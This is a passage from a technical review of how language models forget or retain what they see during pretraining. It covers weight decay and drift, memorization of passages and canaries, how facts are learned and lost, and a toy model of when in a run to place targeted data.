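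The researchers attribute the second factor to drift. The loss on a batch is like a landscape over all possible settings of the weights, and an update is a step downhill from the current weights. By the end of the run the weights have moved, and the same step from there may not lower the batch's loss, or may even raise it. In a simplified model where each batch's loss is locally a parabola, an old batch keeps a low loss only if its coefficient is large and the bottom of its parabola has not moved far. The drift increases with the learning rate and the curvature of the landscape.

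Two runs of the 3.9-billion-parameter model separate the effect of drift from that of averaging. They had the same data, learning rates, weight decay and batch size, and therefore the same coefficients. The re-evaluation curve followed the coefficients closely in the run that started from a fully trained model, but only near the end in the run that started from random weights. Updates thus lose their value fastest near the start of pretraining, when the network is changing the most. What a model learns in the first tenth of pretraining is therefore less likely to last than weight decay alone would predict.

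Forgetting also occurs without weight decay. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) describes a model that retrieves web pages by generating their identifiers, trained with weight decay set to zero. The model still forgot training pairs, and the amount depended on the sum of the learning rates over all later steps. Half of the memory was gone when that sum reached about 0.42. Pairs followed by 5,900 steps at a very low learning rate lasted as well as more recent ones. Since there was no decay to shrink old updates, later updates must have interfered with them.

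A controlled experiment on an official training recipe suggests that interference also matters in ordinary language models. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the 50-billion-token midtraining of the smallest OLMo 2 model, replacing a small part of the data with their own documents. Their baseline was Ai2's released run, which never saw these documents but otherwise used the same text in the same order. They measured each document's advantage as its gain in log-probability per token over this baseline.

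| When the model saw the document | Advantage soon afterwards | Share left at the end | Advantage left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 4,000 | 0.084 | 21% | about 0.018 |
| After step 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% | about 0.018 |

The learning rate fell linearly to zero over the 23,852 steps. Early documents had a strong effect on the model at first, but it mostly faded, ending almost exactly as large as the weak but mostly lasting effect of late documents. Someone who examined only the finished model would therefore conclude that it had forgotten nothing. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the true peaks were higher and true retention was lower than measured.

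Weight decay can explain only part of this loss. Even if the stage had started at the worked example's learning rate and weight decay, decay alone would have left about 70 percent of the first update, but the early documents kept at most 21 percent of their advantage. Interference from later updates probably explains most of the difference.

### Timing data with the curves

*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* also tested its method on a longer run. The researchers took the 3.9-billion-parameter model after 900 billion tokens, when its learning rate had reached zero, then raised the rate and trained for another 18 billion tokens. They placed 1.3 billion tokens of a math-rich mixture either halfway through this extra stage, where the curve was low, or at the very end. The halfway position gave a lower loss on unseen mathematical text at each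 of three learning rates. The differences were small because the mathematics took up only 0.14 percent of all training steps. At the highest learning rate, even the halfway position left the model worse than before the extra training.

The same reasoning may explain a puzzling result from Meta's Llama 3 models. Adding the training questions of two mathematics benchmarks at the end of the run improved the 8-billion-parameter model considerably but did not improve the 405-billion-parameter one. In the larger model, the learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero over the last 40 million tokens, which is about three steps at 16 million tokens a batch. With a weight decay of 0.1, those steps would make up less than a millionth of the final average, so the model could have kept almost nothing from them. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not retrain the model to check it.

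### What a discounted update may leave behind

The coefficient $c_i$ measures how much of an update is still in the weights, not what the update caused. Each later $x_j$ depends on the weights at that step, which depend on everything that came before. Bergsma and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the average ignores this dependence, but they use the average because it helps to predict experimental results. Suppose that an early batch starts to form an internal feature, and later batches strengthen it because it is useful. At the end of the run, the formula would attribute nearly all of the feature to the later batches, although it might not exist without the early one.

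Some evidence suggests that a brief early change can affect the rest of a run. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) used Muon, a newer optimizer, and switched weight decay on for only 320 updates early in training. Across five pairs of runs with 162-million-parameter models, this lowered the final loss by 0.0172 compared with no weight decay and by 0.0074 compared with the best constant setting tested. In a larger model, temporary weight decay helped when it started at 0 or 20 percent of the run but hurt when it started at 60 percent. The early periods of weight decay changed the outcome through the training that followed. This is only an indirect precedent for early data that teaches something specific, because the change was to an optimizer setting and affected general loss.

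Other evidence suggests that a network can entirely lose the influence of its random starting weights. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) found that plain gradient descent with a low learning rate preserved this influence, while it faded fastest under adaptive optimizers, the family that includes AdamW. The influence faded with the total amount of regularization (such as weight decay) rather than with the number of passes through the data. However, a useful early feature may last longer than the random starting weights because later data could reinforce it.

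Data value embeddings, a 2024 method for tracing the influence of training data that accounts for the order of the data, show high impact during warmup, low impact for some time after that and then a gradual rise. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* notes that this disagrees with its own curves, which give early batches very little influence, and suggests using the curves to check such methods. Both results could be right, because a batch could change the course of training considerably even if the finished model predicts it no better than text it was never trained on.

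Re-evaluation curves also can't show whether a general lesson learned early, such as a value, would have lasted without later batches that taught it again. In a shuffled run, every batch teaches roughly the same general lessons, such as grammar and common facts, so loss on an early batch can show only whether the model retained what was peculiar to that batch. If the curve is flat over the first tenth of the run, it shows only that the model has lost those details.

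A model can fit its training examples well without generalizing well to unseen text of the same kind. In the 3.9-billion-parameter experiment, the highest learning rate produced the deepest valley in the re-evaluation curve but the worst loss on unseen mathematics. Loss is an even weaker guide to a model's dispositions. A model trained on stories about honest AI systems might keep admitting its mistakes after its loss on those stories had risen back to the level of unseen text, or stop admitting them while the loss stayed low.

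## How memorized text fades

Verbatim memorization is the easiest kind of early learning to track through a run, because researchers know exactly what text the model saw and can check its output token by token. Published results seem to conflict. In some experiments, models lose text within thousands of steps of last seeing it, but in a test on Pythia, a passage's position in the run did not affect whether the model memorized it.

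### The forgetting baseline

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) interrupted a model's training to show it a batch of new text once, then returned to the usual data, WikiText-103. This dataset contains about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia, and the models went through it dozens of times. The new batch came from the same source. The researchers counted a token as memorized if the model ranked it first among all possible next tokens, a much looser standard than reproducing a whole passage.

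The share of memorized tokens in the special batch fell quickly at first, then more and more slowly, toward a level that Tirumala and colleagues called the forgetting baseline. The baseline was higher in larger models. In a model with 125 million parameters, it hardly depended on when the batch appeared. Injecting the batch in the 14th, 39th or 63rd pass through the data gave baselines within about 0.001 of each other.

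Most of this floor may reflect general skill rather than permanent memory, because it includes tokens that the model would guess correctly without having seen the batch. General skill would also be higher in larger models and wouldn't depend on when the batch was injected. But training on the special batch several times in a row raised the floor by about one percentage point. This points to lasting memory, because general skill can't explain a difference between otherwise identical runs. Spacing the repetitions out changed the floor by only about a tenth as much.

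In many of these experiments, perplexity on the special batch was still rising after the share of correct tokens had levelled off, meaning that the model kept assigning the text lower probability. The earliest injection came after 13 full passes through the data, so these results have little bearing on the early part of a run.

### Random strings

Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, avoided the problem of general skill by using canaries, strings of random tokens that no model could predict from its knowledge of English. They measured the exposure of each canary:

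$$\text{exposure}(s) = \log_2 |S| - \log_2 \text{rank}(s)$$

Here $S$ is the set of all strings that could have been the canary, and $\text{rank}(s)$ is the position of the actual canary when the strings are sorted from lowest model loss to highest. A typical string that the model never saw ranks in the middle, which gives an exposure of 1. Each additional point of exposure halves the number of strings an attacker would have to try.

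They trained a language model of 110 million parameters on a single pass of web text and inserted one batch of canaries, with between 1 and 100 copies of each. Exposure reached about 2 and was back at 1 within 10,000 steps. These memories were weak, since an exposure of 2 only puts the true string in the top quarter of candidates. Memorization was much stronger in a speech-recognition model, where canaries with 20 copies had an exposure of 14.0 when they stopped appearing, 5.6 after 10,000 more steps, and roughly 2 after another 40,000, still slightly above the baseline. In both models, canaries with more copies started higher and took longer to fade.

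A training example can leave a trace in the finished model even when ordinary tests find nothing. In a small image classifier, someone who knew every batch and its order could rerun the training with and without a given example, then check which result matched the real model. This method identified examples from the fifth pass with 97 percent accuracy, even after dozens more passes. Someone who didn't know the batches and their order couldn't separate the effect of one example from the unpredictable effects of all the later ones.

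Jagielski and colleagues proved a version of this for a very simple learner, which estimates the average of some data by gradient descent. Two runs differ only in their first example, which is $v$ in one and $-v$ in the other. After $k$ more random examples, the divergence between the two sets of possible outcomes is at most

$$\frac{2\alpha}{k}\, v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the data and $\alpha$ selects the measure of divergence. The bound shrinks as training continues, and it is larger for unusual examples. This agrees with another of their results, that image classifiers forget hard images more slowly than easy ones. But they also constructed a clustering problem in which a single outlier permanently decides which groups the algorithm merges, however much data follows. It is a toy case of path dependence, and there is no guarantee that later training washes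 out every early example.

### Text confined to one part of the run

Hubble most directly tests how well models retain verbatim text that appears only early in training. Wei and colleagues trained six 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, and inserted the passages during only one half or one quarter of the run. In the versions limited to one quarter, a passage with 256 copies appeared about every 47 steps for 12,000 steps and then never again.

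When the passages appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it had memorized more than a model that saw the same passages throughout the run. Wei and colleagues also tested checkpoints every 2,000 steps on the passages that appeared 256 times. They measured the log-probability of Wikipedia excerpts and how often the model preferred the sentence it had trained on to a paraphrase. Both measures rose until the last copies had appeared and then declined.

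After 75 billion tokens of other text, these tests no longer detected memorization from a concentrated burst of 256 exposures. Wei and colleagues describe their tests as lower bounds on what a model has memorized, and none of the tests measures savings.

The gaps between copies probably matter too. With the same passages inserted throughout training, an 8-billion-parameter model memorized less when it trained on 500 billion tokens than when it trained on 100 billion. Spreading 256 copies over the longer run puts them about 2 billion tokens apart instead of 0.4 billion, which gives the model more time to forget between copies.

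Wei and colleagues also tested how well the model's loss separates inserted texts from similar texts that the model never saw. The scores below are for their 1-billion-parameter model after training on 500 billion tokens, with copies of the inserted texts spread throughout. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Copies in 500B tokens | Book passages | Biographies | Benchmark questions |
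|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A model that had seen none of these texts scored between 0.46 and 0.55, so this test detected no effect from a single copy.

### Why position seemed not to matter

Biderman and colleagues used Pythia to test whether text seen later in training is easier to extract, as several of them expected. They gave the 12-billion-parameter model the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. They counted the successes in each group of 512 consecutive sequences and compared these counts with a Poisson distribution, which they would follow if memorized sequences occurred at random and at a constant rate. The fit was very close, and they concluded that developers can't prevent memorization by moving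 a text to the beginning or end of the run.

They still recommended putting sensitive text at the beginning, so that a developer could notice the memorization before the run ended. Wei and colleagues give the same advice, but because they expect the model to forget the text.

Duplicates explain much of the disagreement. The Pythia test recorded the position of one copy of a passage, but a passage that the model can recite usually has others. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work reporting that most verbatim memorization involves passages with more than five copies in the training data. In a shuffled corpus those copies are scattered, so the model trains on the passage throughout the run, regardless of where the tested copy appears. The test on the deduplicated Pile only partly avoids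 this problem, because a licence or a prayer can still appear inside many different documents, and the model trained on the early part of that data twice.

The statistical comparison was also too coarse to detect a mild trend. Suppose the average number of memorized sequences in a group of 512 rose steadily from nine at the start of the run to eleven at the end. That is a substantial effect of position, but it would increase the variance of the counts by only about 3 percent, which is very hard to see in a plot of how well the counts fit a Poisson distribution.

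Requiring 32 exact tokens also hides changes. A strongly memorized passage can fade considerably and still pass, while a weakly memorized one fails no matter how recently the model saw it. In Hubble, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the larger model's loss, but exact reproduction showed no difference until 16 copies. This is consistent with Kuditipudi and colleagues, who found a faint effect of position in Pythia when they used probabilities instead of exact matches.

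Exact matching is an unreliable test of what even a single model can recite. When Eichin and colleagues repeated the 32-token test on sequences from a published list of Pythia's memorized text, 10 to 20 percent failed, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. The format of the test can also change how models rank. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (Von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) compared ordinary models with models also trained to fill gaps in text. The gap-filling models recovered short or partial spans more often, while the ordinary models were more often confident about long exact continuations.

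*Position* (2026), which Biderman co-wrote, no longer treats the order of training data as unimportant. It cites work in which models progressively forgot earlier data unless they saw it again, and in which later checkpoints memorized new text more readily. It lists three likely influences (spare capacity, the model's command of language and competition from other data) and calls predicting memorization an open problem. On the evidence so far, how well a model remembers a repeated passage depends little on the position of any one copy and a great deal on the time since the last one.

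### Why some passages never fade

Some passages seem permanently memorized because the model can reproduce them without training on an exact copy. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) took 1,000 sequences that the smallest OLMo 2 model could reproduce at step 90,000, replaced every training sequence that contained an exact copy, and trained the model again. The retrained model could still reproduce a significant share of them, which may be because some follow an obvious pattern and others have near-copies elsewhere in the data. A forgetting curve based on exact reproduction can therefore level off well above zero even if the model retains no memory of the original passages.

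The share of the 1,000 sequences that the original model could reproduce varied between checkpoints and was highest at step 90,000, the checkpoint used to select them. Any sample chosen this way will appear to fade afterwards, even if the model's recall is only fluctuating.

Eichin and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Pythia. They compared recited passages, which appear more than five times in the data, with recollected passages, which appear at most five times, and with control passages that the finished model can't reproduce. In the 1-billion-parameter model, loss on the recited passages diverged from loss on the controls by step 256, and loss on the recollected passages did so by step 1,000. They take this as a sign that much memorization happens very early.

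The model can't have memorized most of the recollected passages in the first 1,000 steps. The run had 143,000 steps, so a passage with five copies in random positions had only about a 3 percent chance of appearing that early. The passages were probably easier to predict from the start, or the data contained near-copies that the count missed.

The more useful part of the study concerns what later updates do to a memory. Eichin and colleagues split the change in a passage's loss at each step into contributions from the passage itself, from the other text in the batch and from weight decay. Each contribution has the form

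$$I = -\lVert \Phi \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert \cos(\Phi, u)$$

where $\Phi$ is the gradient of the passage's loss and $u$ is the part of the update that comes from the source in question. The lengths of the two vectors measure how sensitive the passage is to changes in the weights and how far the weights move. The cosine is positive if the update improves the model's recall of the passage, negative if it damages it, and near zero if the weights move in a direction that doesn't affect it.

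For recited passages, the cosine with other training text turned negative at about step 256 and kept falling until the end of training, so training on other text weakened them. Weight decay weakened them too, and most of the damage occurred in the lowest layers. These passages survive because training on new copies restores them, which is consistent with Hubble, where the first-quarter text was lost once its copies stopped. For recollected passages, the cosine stayed near zero, so training on other text mostly doesn't affect them.

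That can't be the whole explanation, because the rare passages that Pythia failed to memorize, the controls, also had near-zero cosines. The recollected passages differed from the controls in how much a passage's own update helped the model learn that passage. The cosine measuring this was about 0.25 for recollected passages and 0.18 for controls, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for recited ones. A rare passage thus seems to last if the model learns it strongly at first and later updates happen not to disturb it. The evidence is fairly thin, because each group had only 32 passages and the updates were simulated at saved checkpoints. The sample also leaves out any rare passage that the model memorized and then forgot, since the two memorized groups included only passages that the finished model could reproduce.

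Larger models probably forget more slowly. Eichin and colleagues found that other text and weight decay did less damage in the larger Pythia models, and Wei and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter model needed fewer copies of a passage to memorize it than their smaller model did. However, Jagielski and colleagues found that size had little effect on forgetting in image classifiers. The experiments that confined text to one part of the run used only models with 1 billion parameters, so a larger model might have kept more of the text from the first quarter. But a run of several trillion tokens would give it far longer to forget, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

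### Which predictions are forgettable

Models also lose the ability to predict text they never trained on. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained a 124-million-parameter model five times, with different starting weights and data orders, and tracked its predictions on a million tokens of unseen text. They measured surprisal, which is the loss in bits, and defined a token's forgettability as the sum of all the rises in its smoothed surprisal curve. Because the models never trained on this text, a rise means that their general expectations changed, not that they lost a stored passage. For example, the models became worse at predicting "lane" after "fast" in the name of the software tool fastlane.

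The best predictor of forgettability was how often a token follows the previous four tokens in the training data. The token's overall frequency explained 8 percent of the variation in forgettability, and this local probability explained another 15 percent. Common words in common phrases are therefore less forgettable than rare combinations. Tokens that continue a word were more forgettable than words that form a single token, and predictions based on longer contexts were slightly more forgettable than others. All the predictors together explained only 27 percent of the variation.

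Forgettability scores correlated at 0.79 between runs, so chance is not a major cause of forgetting. The models seem to pass through similar stages. Chang and colleagues found that early predictions resemble counts of single tokens, then of pairs, then of longer sequences. A change that improves predictions on average can make a particular rare continuation less likely, so a model may forget text in this way even as it improves.

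Some of the losses are temporary. Among the million tokens, 269 were in the most forgettable 5 percent but ended training in the best-predicted 5 percent. For 92 percent of these, surprisal had at some point jumped by more than 2.5 bits before falling again. A jump of that size cuts a token's probability to less than a fifth of its earlier value.

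## How facts are acquired, lost and kept

A model can learn the same fact from many different wordings, so facts might last longer than passages, which have to reappear almost exactly.

### Invented facts in a real training run

Chang, Park and colleagues (a different group from Chang, Tu and Bergen) followed individual facts step by step in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024). They used GPT-4 to write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Then they resumed training OLMo models from saved checkpoints and inserted the passages into ordinary batches of 4 million tokens. Forty passages appeared ten times word for word, 100 steps apart. Another forty appeared ten times in different paraphrases, and the last forty appeared once. Training then continued without the passages for 1,500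 steps, or about 6 billion tokens.

Each passage came with 15 test sentences that ended in a key phrase. Five were copied from the passage, five reworded it, and five required the model to combine several statements from it. The researchers measured the log-probability of the key phrase after every step. It jumped after each exposure, peaking within 50 steps, then declined until the next one. The jump was largest for copied sentences and smallest for those that required combining statements. The gains added up over ten exposures because each began before the previous one had fully faded.

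The decline slowed with time, and a straight line fitted it well when plotted against the logarithm of the training since the last peak:

$$R(t) = a \log_{10}\frac{\tau}{t}$$

Here $R$ is retention, $t$ is the number of tokens since the peak, and $a$ is the retention lost each time $t$ grows tenfold. The line reaches zero at $\tau$. (The published values fit together only with logarithms to base 10.) The baseline is the model just before its first exposure rather than a never-seen model at the same step, but this matters little over 2,500 steps. These are the values for reworded sentences in the 7-billion-parameter model:

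| Checkpoint | Exact repetition | Paraphrases | Paraphrases, batches 16 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 177B tokens | $a$ = 0.24, $\tau$ = 72B | 0.20, 275B | 0.25, 7.9B |
| 500B tokens | 0.25, 95B | 0.23, 87B | 0.32, 2.5B |
| 1.5T tokens | 0.21, 214B | 0.21, 295B | 0.30, 3.2B |

The stage of training made little difference. Later checkpoints gained no more from an exposure to a fact than earlier ones, and where they forgot more slowly, it seems to be because the learning rate was lower. When Chang and colleagues trained all three checkpoints at the same constant rate, the last no longer had an advantage.

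Model size mattered more. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model, even at the same learning rate. Its values of $\tau$ were also mostly larger, but it had a lower learning rate in that comparison, so size may not be the cause.

Smaller batches produced larger jumps but made $\tau$, measured in tokens, much shorter. Much of this drop occurs because a batch 16 times smaller means 16 times as many updates for the same amount of text. Measured in steps, $\tau$ at the middle checkpoint fell less, from about 21,000 to 9,000.

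### How often a fact has to return

If more than $\tau$ passes between mentions of a fact, the model loses the whole gain from one mention before it sees the next, and it starts again from nothing however long the run is. Chang and colleagues call $\tau$ the learnability threshold and suggest that it explains why models know so little about obscure subjects.

In a 2-trillion-token run, using the middle checkpoint's values for paraphrases ($a = 0.23$ and $\tau = 87$ billion tokens), a fact must appear at least 23 times, evenly spaced, for any of the gain from one mention to remain at the next. The last column below gives the total gain remaining from all earlier mentions, assuming that each mention produces the same gain and that each gain fades along the same curve.

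| Mentions in 2T tokens | Gap between mentions | Left of the last gain before the next mention | Left of all earlier gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200B | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 20B | 15% | 0.27 of one gain |
| 1,000 | 2B | 38% | 4.1 gains |

If the gains from each mention of a fact simply add, the curves fitted by Chang and colleagues predict that recall levels off 87 billion tokens after the first mention, because mentions older than that contribute nothing. The level depends on how often the fact appears. Chang and colleagues instead expect the probability of a popular fact to keep increasing as pretraining continues.

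The threshold is very uncertain. The curves stop at about 6 billion tokens, so 87 billion is an extrapolation by a factor of 14, and small changes in slope would change it greatly. The fits also describe gains from ten closely spaced exposures, and gains from a single mention may fade differently. Chang and colleagues warn that the threshold probably varies with the type of fact, for example with how many related or conflicting facts appear in the data.

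Other experiments suggest the order of magnitude is about right. For their 1-billion-parameter model, the later two checkpoints gave thresholds between 13 and 135 billion tokens. In Hubble's model of that size, biographies that appeared four times in 500 billion tokens, or once every 125 billion, left almost no detectable trace. Those that appeared 16 times, or once every 31 billion, left a modest one. *Train Once, Answer All* spread benchmark questions and their answers through a run of 210 billion tokens. Four copies of each question raised the model's score by about one percentage point, and 144 copies by 19.

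The same study also adjusted how often invented facts appeared during the run. Every 1,000 steps, software measured how likely the model was to give the right answers and changed the frequency so that recall followed a rising target. The passages containing these facts took up only 26 million tokens, and the finished model answered 25 percent of the questions about them correctly. This shows that a developer can maintain rare facts by repeating them in relatively few tokens, but it does not show that the facts would last without the repetition.

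A minimum frequency could also result from limited capacity. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that the amount models learn changes abruptly as the share of knowledge-rich data or model size increases, and that the threshold frequency follows a power law in model size. Earlier work summarized in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) found that the number of facts a model can store is proportional to its parameter count. A small model might therefore fail to learn rare facts because common ones fill its capacity, even if it forgot nothing between mentions.

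### Paraphrase and exact repetition

Chang and colleagues conclude that models forget paraphrased facts more slowly than repeated ones, and suggest this is one reason why removing duplicates from training data helps. Their results support this only weakly. Exact repetition gave larger jumps, even on reworded sentences, and by step 2,000 the two groups were at a similar level. When tested on reworded sentences, models forgot paraphrased facts more slowly at the first two checkpoints, but at the same rate as repeated facts at the third. With small batches, they forgot repeated facts slightly more slowly at all three.

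Paraphrases have a much clearer effect on whether a model can use a fact than on whether it forgets it. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) cites an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which paraphrasing raised recall of biographical facts from 9.7 to 96.6 percent. According to *Facts in Stats* (2025), earlier work found that a model fine-tuned to answer questions can recall a fact only if the pretraining data contained it in several wordings. These results are compatible with the weak effect on forgetting, because a model trained without paraphrases may keep a fact just as long but be able to produce it only when prompted with the original wording.

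### Real facts

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) tracked real facts instead of invented ones. They trained models on Wikipedia and labelled every mention of each person, place or thing, including indirect ones such as "the team", so they knew which facts appeared at which training step. They tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and counted the facts it had gained or lost since the previous test.

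The model learned frequent facts more often than rare ones, as expected, but it also lost them more often. It knew few of the rare facts to begin with, so it had few of them to lose. It lost 5.2 percent of the facts with over 1,000 mentions, which seems hard to reconcile with a threshold based on frequency, but some of the losses may be small fluctuations in probability where the correct answer was only slightly more likely than the alternatives.

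Among the most frequently mentioned facts, those the model answered correctly had a larger share of mentions that explicitly named both the subject and the answer. Counting all mentions may therefore overstate how many chances the model had to learn a fact.

Frequency also matters when a finished model trains on new documents. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that it was the strongest predictor of whether models acquired or retained updated knowledge, and that models learned almost nothing about rarely mentioned subjects. When one model trained on the same documents for 100 passes, its factual recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, while its perplexity kept improving before levelling off.

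### Whether young networks forget more

*Retentive or Forgetful?* (Cao, Tang and colleagues, 2023) suggested that neural networks have to learn to retain facts. The researchers trained two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, on 23 kinds of fact, such as native languages and manufacturers, with 10,000 facts of each kind. They trained the models on one kind at a time and repeated the cycle many times.

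Networks that began with random weights did well on each kind just after training on it, but their score on it often dropped to zero after they trained on the next kind, and repetition hardly helped. Their score on a kind was mostly predicted by how similar its answers were to those of the kind they had just trained on, with an average correlation above 0.9 for almost every kind. They seem to have learned little more than which answers were currently common.

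Pretrained networks also forgot at first, but they retained more in each cycle until they held all the kinds of fact at once. Related facts interfered with each other more than unrelated ones did. For example, training on people's native and working languages damaged recall of official languages more than training on occupations and record labels did. Some losses were temporary. After training on a kind of fact with very few possible answers, such as continents, recall of another kind could collapse and then return at the next step. Mixing several kinds together made these collapses smaller and less frequent, which is encouraging for ordinary pretraining, where every batch is a mixture.

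Cao and colleagues also pretrained a new BERT for 1.5 million steps and ran the same test on its checkpoints. The model had become retentive by step 80,000, about 5 percent of the way through, and later checkpoints could hold more facts. However, BERT's pretraining data included Wikipedia, which probably stated many of the test facts, so some of the apparent improvement in memory may have been prior knowledge.

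The invented facts avoid this problem. The earliest 7-billion-parameter checkpoint, from about 8 percent of the way through pretraining, forgot them at about the same rate as the middle one. The 1-billion-parameter model was much less stable at about 5 percent of its run, and its retention mostly didn't fit a straight line. Chang and colleagues tested no earlier checkpoints. A network may therefore be unusually prone to forgetting in the first few percent of pretraining, perhaps for longer if it is small, but there is little sign that this lasts through the whole first tenth.

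### Knowledge entropy

Other evidence seems to point the opposite way, with memory getting worse as pretraining continues. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, studied the feed-forward layers, where earlier research had located much of a model's factual knowledge. Each of these layers produces a weighted sum of stored vectors, and the current token determines the weights, or coefficients. The researchers averaged the size of each coefficient over many tokens, divided by the layer's total to get shares $p_i$, and computed

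$$H = \sum_{\text{layers}} \Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

Knowledge entropy is high when a model draws on many vectors about equally. It fell throughout pretraining in both sizes of OLMo. Vectors with larger coefficients receive larger updates, so Kim and colleagues argue that new knowledge increasingly overwrites the same few vectors.

They tested this by training checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model on 210 million tokens of biomedical abstracts, with invented facts mixed in. They measured gain as the relative improvement in log-probability on those facts, and loss as the relative drop in average score on six general benchmarks.

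| Starting checkpoint | Gain, learning rate 0.0004 | Loss | Gain, learning rate 0.0001 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% of the run | 25.2% | 10.5% | 21.6% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 24.8% | 12.9% | 23.0% | 3.2% |
| 75% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 23.7% | 4.6% |
| 100% | 18.8% | 19.5% | 22.6% | 7.3% |

At the higher learning rate, later checkpoints learned less and lost more of their general ability. But the early checkpoints had already been training at about that rate, while for the final one it was a sudden large increase. At the lower rate, the difference in learning nearly disappeared, although later checkpoints still lost more general ability.

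Knowledge entropy correlated strongly with both learning (0.94) and forgetting (-0.96), but any quantity that changes steadily during pretraining would do the same. Entropy also fell only slightly, with all values between 143.3 and 143.9 in one plot for the 1-billion-parameter model. The best evidence for a causal role comes from another experiment, in which Kim and colleagues increased the activity of the least active half of the vectors in the final checkpoint. The altered checkpoint learned more and forgot less, but it still did worse than a mid-run checkpoint with similar entropy, and the same change harmed earlier checkpoints.

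These results concern a switch to a new subject, and Kim and colleagues do not settle whether the same happens within pretraining. Chang and colleagues' experiment with invented facts is closer to that case, and they found no comparable decline. Kim and colleagues also found that the ability to learn new facts improved until about 15 percent of the way through a run, then declined.

### Facts from the first tenth of a run

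Chang and colleagues fitted thresholds at the earliest checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model. The lowest was 72 billion tokens, for tests on reworded sentences after exact repetition, and the highest was 1.1 trillion, for tests that required combining statements after training on paraphrases. All of them are shorter than the 1.8 trillion tokens that follow the first tenth of a 2-trillion-token run. If a developer puts stories about AI systems only in that first tenth, the finished model will probably not remember the name of a character who appears nowhere else.

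Most of this loss comes from the amount of later training and its high learning rate, not from how immature the network was when it trained on the stories. Moving the stories from the first 2 percent of the run to the next 8 percent might avoid a period of unstable learning but would hardly shorten the training that follows.

The falling learning rate late in a run should slow forgetting somewhat, and the straight-line decline in recall may level off before it reaches zero. The experiments measured only recall, so a model that can no longer recall a fact might still relearn it faster than a new one. For a fact that recurs throughout the run, the curves suggest that removing the early mentions would barely change the finished model's recall, but none of these studies tested this.

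## Repeating data on a schedule: front-loading, interleaving and replay

Models forget much of what they learned from data once it stops appearing in training, so a developer with a limited amount of targeted data has to decide when in the run to use it. Saving it all for the end leaves the least time for forgetting. Spreading it out also has advantages, but a simple forgetting curve can't capture them.

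### A toy model of placement

The following calculation is an illustration and does not describe any real model. A run has 100,000 steps, and the developer can show the model a lesson 100 times. Each exposure adds one unit of memory, and after $\Delta$ further steps the share of it that remains is

$$r(\Delta) = \left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{100}\right)^{-0.5}$$

This curve falls quickly and then slowly. An exposure keeps 71 percent of its effect after 100 steps, 10 percent after 10,000 and 3 percent after 90,000. The developer spaces the 100 exposures evenly across the first tenth of the run, the whole run or the last tenth, and adds up their remaining effects.

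| Placement | Sum over $k = 0, \dots, 99$ | Units left at step 100,000 | Units left after 10,000 more steps without the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10% | $\sum (901.5 + k)^{-0.5}$ | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Throughout | $\sum (6 + 10k)^{-0.5}$ | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| Last 10% | $\sum (1.5 + k)^{-0.5}$ | 18.1 | 8.3 |

In the middle row, for example, the exposures are 1,000 steps apart and the latest is 500 steps old, so the terms are $6^{-0.5}$, $16^{-0.5}$, $26^{-0.5}$ and so on. The ten exposures in the last tenth of the run supply 1.7 of the 6.1 units, and the ten in the first tenth supply 0.3. Dropping those first ten would lower the total by about 5 percent, so on these assumptions the earliest exposures add very little to the model's final memory of a lesson repeated throughout the run.

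The ranking follows from the assumptions that exposures add up and that each one only fades, which make later placement always better. The size of the gap depends on the forgetting curve. With an exponent of −1 instead of −0.5, the totals are 0.1, 0.6 and 4.6, so late placement leaves more than 40 times as much as early placement, instead of about 6 times. With the straight-line curves that Chang and colleagues fitted to facts, which reach zero, early placement could leave nothing.

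Over another 10,000 steps without the lesson, late placement also loses the most, more than half of its total, compared with a quarter for even placement and 5 percent for early placement. The late model is still ahead after those steps, but a test at the end of pretraining would exaggerate its lead.

### What the toy model leaves out

Each exposure in the toy model adds a full unit, even when the lesson is already well learned. Real learning saturates, so 100 exposures packed into 10,000 steps would be partly wasted, which favors spreading them out.

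The toy model also has no savings and assumes that practice never slows forgetting. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) found that models memorizing one random string after another became faster at memorizing new strings and slower to forget old ones.

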